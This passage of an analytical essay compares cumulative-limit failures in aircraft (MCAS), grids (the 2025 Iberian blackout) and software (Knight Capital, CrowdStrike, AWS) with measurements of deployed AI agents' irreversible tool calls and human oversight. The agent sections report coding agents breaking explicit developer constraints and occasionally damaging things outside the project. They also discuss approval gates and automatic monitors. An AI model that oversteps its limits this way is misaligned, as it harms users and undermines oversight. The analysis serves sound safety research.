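Operators base the size of the fast reserve on a "reference incident". ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* defines this as the largest sudden gap between generation and demand that the grid is meant to withstand. For continental Europe, it is 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear units. After such a loss, the frequency should stay within 0.8 hertz of its target and settle within 0.2 hertz.

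Under the current policy, 3,000 megawatts is only the starting point. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), which regulators approved in January 2025, sets out a test by simulation:

1. Assume a fast reserve of 3,000 megawatts.
2. Simulate at least 200 years of operation, with random equipment failures and the swings in frequency that electricity trading causes.
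3. Count how often the frequency goes outside its limits or changes too quickly.
4. If this happens more than once per 20 simulated years, add 100 megawatts and run the simulation again.

Operators must repeat the exercise every two years. According to the minutes of the System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (2025), ACER expects the method to raise the reserve above 3,000 megawatts, never to lower it. The operators still accept a small risk that the reserve will fall short, just as Honeywell's engineers accepted that a rare combination of gusts and turns could use up an actuator's travel.

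The reserve is also spread across many operators. ENTSO-E lists an obligation of 516 megawatts for France in 2025 and 14 megawatts for Slovenia. If France's whole share malfunctioned and acted in the wrong direction, the grid's imbalance would grow by 516 megawatts instead of shrinking by 516. That difference of 1,032 megawatts is about a third of the reference incident.

The arrangement usually works well. In 2025, the frequency was more than 0.05 hertz off target for 13,922 minutes, or 2.6% of the year, within the permitted 15,000 minutes. It was never more than 0.8 hertz off. But these figures cover the area as a whole, so they are a poor measure of local failures, such as the major blackout in Spain and Portugal that year.

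At the committee's meeting, Luca Guenzi of the turbine manufacturers' association EU Turbines objected that the sizing method leaves out step-by-step losses of generation. Rainer Fronius of the power-plant association VGBE added that wind farms can lose more power than the method allows for, over a few minutes rather than all at once. The chair replied that a revision of the EU's grid rules should consider these points.

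The objection is serious because, as with the agent's invoices, a limit on each event doesn't limit the total. Suppose the grid loses 2,000 megawatts and then another 2,000 five minutes later. Each loss is smaller than the reference incident, but together they exceed a 3,000-megawatt reserve unless slower reserves have already taken over at least 1,000 megawatts.

### Protective trips and safe states

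Some fast automatic actions are large on purpose. In a protective trip, a device automatically disconnects or shuts something down to protect itself or the plant. A household circuit breaker cuts off a whole circuit in a fraction of a second, and a power station's protection system can disconnect the entire station.

Engineers allow trips partly because waiting would be worse. By the time someone had looked into a short circuit, the wiring might be on fire. The need for speed wouldn't justify such a large action by itself, but engineers also choose in advance what will trigger a trip and what it will do, so they can study and test the result before anyone relies on it. Finally, a trip puts the equipment in a state they have judged safe. A disconnected circuit can't overheat, and it can stay disconnected until an electrician has found the fault.

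That state may be safe only for the equipment. Tripping a power station protects its generators, but the grid suddenly loses their output. Grid engineers limit the consequences by preparing the rest of the grid, including the fast reserve, to cover such losses. This preparation can fail if many stations trip together, as investigators of some large blackouts have found.

Shutting a system down isn't always safe. A helicopter can't shut down in mid-air, so a US rule requires it to remain flyable after a failure. On the UH-1, the pilot could switch off the stabilisation and fly by hand. On the EH101, if one flight control computer fails, the other can drive all the actuators needed to control the aircraft.

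Grid controllers have a third option, which is to freeze their output. The *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* describes a "frozen" mode in which the automatic controller keeps sending its last output even if the frequency changes. The controller still calculates the error, and an operator can replace the output by hand.

Restarting the controller after a freeze also needs care, because its output depends partly on a running sum of past errors that may no longer reflect the grid's present condition. The policy therefore recommends that operators consider resetting the sum before they return the controller to normal.

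### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

An agent's safe state depends on the task and on how far the agent has got. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one while the company's website is closed to changes. Whether a supervisor can stop it safely depends on the order of its steps. If it copies all the records, checks them, switches the website over and only then deletes the old database, it can be stopped between any two steps without losing anything. If it deletes each record as soon as it has copied it, stopping halfway leaves both databases incomplete, and the website may fail for half the customers.

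Cutting off an agent's access to its tools is the closest equivalent to opening a circuit breaker. It prevents new actions but doesn't complete or undo unfinished ones. If the agent has taken a website offline for maintenance, the website stays offline. If it has sent a payment but not recorded it, the next agent may pay the same bill again. In that case, it would be safer to let the first agent record the payment before stopping it.

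A system can also return to its starting point, but only if someone has prepared the compensating steps, as in the database jobs that Garcia-Molina and Salem described. Freezing works only if the situation allows a delay. A grid controller can hold its output for a while because the fast reserve is still responding and an operator can step in. But if an agent freezes after sending a customer half of its instructions, the customer may act on them before anyone takes over.

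Engineers can choose a circuit breaker's safe state once, because the breaker does only one job. A company could do something similar for an agent that processes the same kind of invoice every day, by marking where it may stop and putting any deletion or payment as late as possible. This is much harder for an agent that decides its steps as it goes, because nobody can examine them in advance. The argument for protective trips therefore applies better to routine tasks than to open-ended ones.

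A stopped agent also faces a restart problem like the grid controller's. Its plan may be based on what it read before the stop, and a colleague may have paid the bill or restored the file since then. Before it continues, it should check the current state of the accounts and files and drop any steps that no longer apply.

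## Accident investigations of aircraft, grids and conventional software

Honeywell's engineers and Europe's grid operators set their limits before anything had gone wrong. Investigators examining accidents afterwards have more than once found that each fast action stayed within its own limit but the total did not. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal happened in physical plants. Three failures of conventional software help show whether the problem predates AI.

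### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack, the engines tend to push the nose up even more. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that responds to a high angle of attack by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

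A single MCAS command had modest authority. According to the FAA (2020), MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees per command, with a lower limit at high airspeeds, where the stabiliser has more effect. A full 2.5-degree command therefore took about nine seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel, or disable MCAS with two cutout switches.

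But nothing limited the sum of the commands. If the sensor still indicated a high angle of attack after a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS issued another command five seconds after the pilot released them. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, whatever its position. If a pilot answered a full command with a one-second tap on the switches, two commands would move the stabiliser nearly 5 degrees in about 25 seconds. The stabiliser stays in place when a command ends, as *x* does in the undamped plant *x*′ = *u*. After several commands, pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves.

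The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how this happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. The left sensor showed an angle of attack about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and about five seconds later it moved again. They then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each movement, though the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died.

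In March 2019, a similar sensor failure led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. That crew apparently did use the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that someone later switched the electric trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots made two brief trim inputs.

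Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would notice an unwanted stabiliser movement and immediately trim it out. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. Under these assumptions, repeated MCAS commands would hardly matter, because pilots would cancel each one before the next started and the total would never exceed 2.5 degrees. The cumulative limit on MCAS therefore depended on a prediction about how pilots would behave.

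That prediction had weak support. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the right speed for the right time, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The stabiliser moved intermittently, stopping whenever the pilots trimmed and starting again later, which may have made it look less like a runaway. Boeing rated an unwanted activation "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and kept that rating in 2016 when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

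The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examines whether poor communication contributed to this. It describes MCAS as having gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded at the time that an average crew with no warning could do the same, though one success was weak evidence about average crews. In November 2018 the agency ordered a revised pilot procedure as an interim measure, and the second aircraft crashed four months later.

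The case also shows a weakness in the helicopter rule described above, which allows an actuator any amount of authority if an ordinary pilot can cope with its failure. Airliners have a very similar rule, and according to the NTSB, Boeing's assumptions were consistent with it. Both rules depend on an accurate estimate of what an ordinary pilot will do with several alarms sounding at once.

Boeing's repair directly limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Even if pilots interrupt it, its total movement during that event can't exceed one command, at most 2.5 degrees. A separate limit stops MCAS before the stabiliser reaches a position that would leave the pilots too little elevator movement to control the aircraft.

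The position limit is useful because a limit per event works only if events are counted correctly. A sensor whose reading swung up and down could make one fault look like many events. Boeing added signal processing to prevent this, and the software now ignores the sensors if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, the readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees respectively. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

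### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people lost electricity, for as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the outage the first European blackout caused by overvoltage, meaning voltage too high for the equipment.

Voltage on a grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that produces it, such as a long line carrying little current, raises the voltage.

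Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts the half hour before the collapse. Power flows across Europe twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the Spanish lines less heavily loaded and raised the voltage. At 12:32:00 the voltage began to climb at many points, while large wind and solar plants were reducing their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so they now absorbed less. This raised the voltage further, and then plants began to disconnect.

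| Time | Event | Generation lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose their solar plants | 727 MW | 1,082 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW | 2,010 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe | | |
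| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | | |

The split came only 24 seconds after the first trip. Power Magazine reports a loss of more than 2,500 megawatts in 78 seconds, which seems to include the plants that had reduced their output earlier. Even that total is below the 3,000 megawatts that continental Europe's fast reserve is sized to cover, so the lost generation was a smaller problem than the voltage.

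Each trip protected the equipment behind it. But when a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output become lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage at the remaining plants, and some of those then trip too. Once the voltage was high enough to trip plants, the grid amplified the disturbance. Each plant could lose only its own output, but that did not usefully limit the total loss. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, adds that many renewable plants share a substation, so a single protective device could disconnect several.

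Normal operation also left almost no margin before disconnection. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a reading of 435.4 kilovolts for one of the substation trips, although the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. Some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a short spike.

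Automatic load shedding, the grid's last defence, disconnects customers when the frequency falls, so that demand matches the remaining generation. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, found that load shedding on its transmission grid worked correctly, and the expert panel found that the defence plans of both countries worked as designed. But the plans were designed for a different emergency. In this one, frequency began to fall only about two seconds before the split, after high voltage had already caused the damage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

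More heavy rotating machinery on the grid would not have helped much. When the panel simulated the event with more of it, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. The mass of such machinery slows changes in frequency, but the danger in this event came from voltage. This weakens the view that physical plants are safe because they are heavy.

Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have lowered the voltage. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. To reconnect a reactor, a person had to decide to do so and then follow a switching procedure. The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first trip, and another 24 seconds before the split.

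Switching by hand had been adequate while voltage changed slowly. On 28 April the grid became faster, and the timescale separation between it and its operators disappeared. A designer who checks this separation only under ordinary conditions can therefore be wrong about it in an emergency.

The panel, led by experts from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, counts the manually switched reactors among the causes. It recommends automatic control of the reactors, generators that respond to the voltage itself, and a normal upper limit of 420 kilovolts. It also recommends that operators check protection settings and prepare defence plans for fast changes in voltage. Most of these measures would replace slow manual control of voltage with fast automatic control. Red Eléctrica's own recommendations include a review of generators' protection settings and more resources for controlling voltage.

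### Knight Capital's missing counter

Trading firms had automated fast actions with lasting effects long before AI agents existed. Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how that program failed on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

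The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which removed this cumulative limit from the old function. Nobody expected the function to run again, and Knight did not retest it after the change.

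In July 2012, Knight installed new software on the program's servers, and a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the server sent orders to the market without stopping. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

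The average trade was for about 100 shares and contributed about $115 to the loss. Multiplying that $115 by roughly 1,500 trades a second and by 2,700 seconds (*h* × *r* × *T*) gives the whole loss. As with the agent that pays invoices, a large loss did not require any single large action.

Knight did have limits. One kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, as these were. The account where the unwanted shares were piling up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped orders when the account exceeded it, and Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

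Senior staff saw the account growing as soon as the market opened. Knight's computers had already sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Finding and stopping the source took longer than noticing the problem. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function began to run on those as well. In the formula, *T* has to include the time people spend on a wrong diagnosis.

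The repair was a limit that an SEC rule already required of brokers, one that automatically blocked orders once they passed a preset amount of capital. Knight's case was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Knight paid $12 million and agreed to hire a consultant to review, among other things, whether its capital limits could stop an order before it went out. A limit that relied on a person noticing it on a screen would have made little difference at 1,500 trades a second.

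### CrowdStrike's fast and slow releases

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an unhandled error can crash the whole computer. The company updates this software in two ways. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the slower one, which is for the program's code. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on new code, then releases it to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

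The faster path carries what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, which describes new kinds of attack for the program to detect. An automatic validator checked each item, but CrowdStrike stress-tested only the first item of each type and did not release items in stages. CrowdStrike treated this content differently for speed, since attackers can use any hours that a staged release takes. CrowdStrike emphasises that the content is configuration data and not code, but that distinction offered little protection because the harm depended on what the program did with the data.

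CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch between the 21 fields defined for one type of content and the 20 values the program supplied to compare with them. Earlier items accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing one, and four releases in March and April caused no trouble. The item released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. The validator was also built for 21 values, so it approved the item. The program then read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

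CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online.

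CrowdStrike added two limits that had been missing. The program now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so the same mistake can't crash a computer. New content also goes to a small group of machines first and spreads to larger groups only if those machines keep working. If the first group had held 1% of the affected devices, the same file would have crashed about 85,000 devices. Unlike the length check, the staged release also limits how many machines an unforeseen error can crash.

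CrowdStrike's other changes included testing every field and giving customers more control over when they receive new content. However, staging leaves the last customers to receive an update exposed to new attacks for longer.

### Amazon's deleted addresses

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like the internet's address book. One automatic component, the planner, writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three others, called enactors, put the plans into effect independently of one another, so that the failure of one doesn't stop the rest. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong in Northern Virginia on 19 October 2025:

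1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second enactor installed a much newer plan.
3. The first enactor, relying on its old check, replaced the newer plan with its own.
4. The second enactor cleaned up outdated plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

Every address for the regional service disappeared at once, and new connections failed. The deletion also prevented the automation from installing another plan, so people had to make the repair by hand. Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

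Other AWS systems kept failing after DynamoDB's addresses were restored. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew its hold on each one every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When the database returned, so many renewals were waiting that they expired faster than the system could complete them. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Customers could not start new virtual servers normally until 14 hours after the outage began. In terms of Tikhonov's theorem, deleting the addresses had pushed the system out of its basin of attraction.

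The recovery then set off a failure similar to the cascade in Spain. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, automatically remove any machine that fails a health check. Some healthy machines failed the check because they had not yet received their network settings. As the results kept changing, the automation took more and more capacity out of service, and the remaining machines could not always handle the traffic. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal and returned the healthy machines to service.

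AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide and planned to fix the timing fault and add protections against installing a wrong DNS plan before turning the automation on again. It is also adding "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This is a cumulative limit on protective trips. Such a limit would be harder to impose on power stations, because a generator forced to stay connected may be damaged, whereas a web server kept in service by mistake usually loses only some requests.

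### Whether the break came with AI

None of these failures involved an AI agent. CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but the faulty content was separate from them. Fast actions whose total effect is unbounded therefore existed before agents. They also occur in physical systems, such as the plants in Spain that disconnected to protect their equipment.

How far the damage spread seems to have depended more on how systems were connected than on whether software controlled them. Every 737 MAX had the fault in MCAS, but each crash also required a faulty sensor on that aircraft. One CrowdStrike file reached millions of computers, and no additional fault was needed on each one. The Spanish and Portuguese plants shared a grid, so a disturbance near Granada could affect the whole peninsula.

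Software removed most of the delay. MCAS needed nine seconds for a full command, and the Lion Air crew fought it for minutes, whereas Amazon's addresses vanished as soon as the plan was deleted. Software also made the repairs easy. Adding Knight's missing counter and CrowdStrike's missing length check required ordinary programming and no new science.

Those repairs were easy to specify because each program had one job. A program that fills orders should stop when the order is filled. An agent that both pays bills and releases software would need a separate limit for each kind of action.

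### How often limits hold

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, European rules call for an expert panel when a grid incident is severe enough. AWS promises to publish summaries of failures with broad and significant effects. There is seldom a report when a limit works.

Overall accident rates are only weak evidence on whether the consequences of fast actions in aircraft are bounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, which suggests that the bounds hold on the great majority of flights. But this rate covers crashes from every cause, and it can't show how often a pilot rescued a flight after an automatic system went wrong.

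Grids provide a few documented successes. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) describes how a lightning strike in Britain led to the loss of two large generation sources and many small ones. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and load shedding, which operated for the first time in eleven years, cut off about 1.1 million customers. Everyone had power again within 90 minutes, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *Great Britain power system disruption review*, although transport problems lasted much of the day.

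In July 2021, a wildfire in France caused a short circuit that led to Spain and Portugal being disconnected from the rest of the European grid. Red Eléctrica's *Electricity supply restored in those areas of Spain affected by an incidente* (2021) credits protective equipment that worked correctly, and the first line to France was working again about 36 minutes after the fire struck. In July 2025, load shedding failed in part of the Czech Republic. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) attributes this to the large gap between generation and demand in an isolated area. Four events that were all severe enough to be investigated can't show how often such protection succeeds.

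A missing limit can also go unnoticed while nothing goes wrong. Knight's old function had no working counter for seven years, and nobody noticed because nobody ran it. CrowdStrike's miscount caused no failure in four releases, and the company gave their success as one of its reasons for trusting the fifth. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash landed safely. The captain reported warnings about airspeed and altitude to an engineer, but the next crew took off with the same fault.

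## Measurements of what deployed AI agents do

Companies that run AI agents have records of ordinary actions as well as failures. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents had made through its public API. About 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Both shares may be higher for irreversible calls, because companies may guard those more closely. If the 80% applied to them too, about 1,600 of the irreversible calls would have come from agents with no apparent safeguard.

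### How Anthropic classified the calls

Claude classified the calls one at a time, reading each with the customer's instructions to the agent and the conversation so far. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data, so they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could. When Claude reported no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound, although some customers may review actions in ways that Claude had no record of.

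The conversation so far shows what an agent did earlier, but not what it did next or what the customer's other agents were doing. A $50 refund therefore looks the same whether it is the only one that day or the first of ten thousand.

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose one coding agent edits files 990 times, and ten other agents each send one email to a customer. Only 1% of the calls are irreversible, but ten of the eleven agents have made one. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, so the 0.8% may be a poor estimate for agents that handle sales or payments.

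### What 0.8% implies for a long task

Most tasks take many calls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to an average of about ten actions, sometimes more than 100. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 28.5 million calls by agents that run on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with an average of 45.6 calls per session.

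If every call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one irreversible action in 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%.

For 40 calls it would be about 27%.

Real calls are not independent, because an agent that emails customers sends many emails and one that tidies a private folder sends none. Suppose that all agents make the same number of calls, but only 4% of agents make any irreversible ones, and one in five of those agents' calls is irreversible. The overall share of irreversible calls is still 0.8%, but now only about 4% of 100-call runs contain any, and those runs contain about 20 each.

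Assuming that calls are independent doesn't give the worst case either. If no run had more than one irreversible call, 80% of 100-call runs would contain one. Irreversible calls could be spread out roughly this way if agents usually publish their work at the end of a task. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions, an agent's last calls after a request are most often commands that save or upload its work.

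| How irreversible calls are distributed | 100-call runs with at least one | Average number in each such run |
|---|---|---|
| A few runs contain nothing else | 0.8% | 100 |
| 4% of agents make them all | 4% | 20 |
| Independently | 55% | 1.4 |
| Never more than one per run | 80% | 1 |

The best safeguard depends on how irreversible actions are distributed across runs. If each run has one, an approval gate interrupts the reviewer only once per run. With 20 in a run, the reviewer may stop reading the requests, and a cumulative limit becomes more useful.

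The available evidence on clustering concerns mistakes, not irreversible actions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. When a session contained such an episode, the next session on the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. This may be because some projects are harder or some developers are quicker to complain, but either explanation would make the calculation that assumes independence unreliable.

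### How closely people watch coding agents

In Claude Code, a turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic reports that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. If an agent made one call every five seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain 540 calls. At the average rate for Anthropic's customers, about four of those calls would be irreversible, and a user who checked only at the end of the turn would be too late to prevent them.

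Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Monitoring seems reasonable for editing code, because a user who interrupts a bad edit can still reverse it. It would work less well for an agent that sends emails, because an interruption can stop only emails that haven't been sent yet.

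People were also less involved in harder tasks. Of the calls Anthropic's customers made on the simplest tasks, 87% showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, Claude partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting.

The later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that approval was a weak check. Users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to have examined plans much more carefully than individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

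On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checking the default on its individual and team plans. A separate program now reviews each tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Many users have therefore stopped working in the way that the February approval figures describe. At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. The program also blocks actions that are not irreversible and can make mistakes, so this figure is not the rate of irreversible actions.

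### The tools that agents can use

Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools for AI agents in *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish them in bundles called servers, of which Stein found 19,388.

A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason and those that act, meaning they change something outside the agent. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of "total usage" (the abstract's term) over the 16 months to February 2026.

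That share is based on downloads rather than on calls by agents. It covers only the 3,854 servers for which Stein could find download counts, and it treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. For example, if 100 people download a calendar server with eight tools that read appointments and two that change them, the method counts 800 uses of reading tools and 200 uses of tools that act, even if no agent ever changes an appointment. Stein cautions that downloads may mostly indicate which tools developers are trying out.

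Only 36% of all the published tools take actions. The rise in downloads came mainly from popular tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer. This rise doesn't measure how many actions are irreversible, because editing a file and transferring money both count as actions. The number of servers with payment tools is more informative, and it grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

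MCP tools also receive few of the calls that coding agents make. In *SWE-chat* they received 27,327 of nearly two million, or 1.4%. Agents do much of their work through the shell, which runs any command typed as text. It received 37% of the calls that Richards and colleagues collected. A catalogue can't usefully put the shell in one class, because the shell can both list the files in a folder and erase them.

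### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by whether an agent's user could undo their effects. Sufi then reviewed a sample of the labels.

| Class | Tools | Share of registry | Labels the reviewer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, such as reading | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover, for example because another person must help | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
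| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Only 203 of the tools change anything, and 57% of those are in the irreversible class. That share is much higher than 0.8% partly because a tool's basic label is based on the broadest effect it can have. For example, a tool that can run any database command goes in a severe class even if agents mostly use it to look things up.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with help from AI, and they warn against treating the shares as measured rates of irreversible behaviour. Sufi rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft label for 75, or 50.7%. He chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for six. His ratings are not an independent check, because he is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

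The 50.7% probably understates agreement across the whole registry. The sample included every restorable and compensable tool, where disagreement was greatest, but only a tenth of the tools with no effect. Weighting each class by its actual size raises agreement to about 74%. With the same weighting, Sufi's ratings would put about 31% of all tools in the irreversible class instead of 21.5%. That estimate is rough, since the 34 tools he checked in the largest class represent 333.

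The disagreement matters most for the restorable tools, because a designer would be most willing to leave those to a fast loop. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, Sufi confirmed one and moved 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Some differences came from whether to count the possibility that an outsider had seen the change, and others from who could reverse it.

Tool developers can also attach their own hints, such as "read-only". Of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, 118 had hints that implied a different class from the registry's. Ten tools in the irreversible class had the read-only hint, so a program that trusted the hints would let an agent use them freely.

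A label that is correct for a tool can be wrong for a particular use of it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a set of 20 test tasks for agents, including one in which an agent must wait for a board's approval before changing a record. The tool that updates the record is reversible, because another call can reset the field. But if the agent makes the change before the board approves it, resetting the field does not make that change authorised.

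### Tools available, calls made and harm done

Reversibility is separate from severity, so harm needs its own measurement.

Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one per 1,900 sessions, the damage was hard to reverse. In five of those 11, the agent damaged something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases.

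The count of 11 is sensitive to labelling errors. A language model judged how severe the damage was, and it matched human experts on only 64% of a test sample. If 1% of the 1,361 episodes that it labelled easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, the count would more than double. The study also includes only problems that developers raised in the conversation, so it would miss a leak that nobody noticed.

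Supervision probably kept the damage low. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the error in 91% after the developer objected and in only 3% without being told. An aircraft's inner loop corrects its own errors continuously. The method would miss errors that agents fixed before a developer could object, so this comparison somewhat understates how often they correct themselves.

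Instructions were also a poor substitute for enforced limits. In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint from the developer. An agent can ignore an instruction not to delete anything, unlike an aileron, which cannot move past its stop.

| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools that can act | 36% | Stein |
| Estimated tool downloads that went to tools that act | 65% | Stein |
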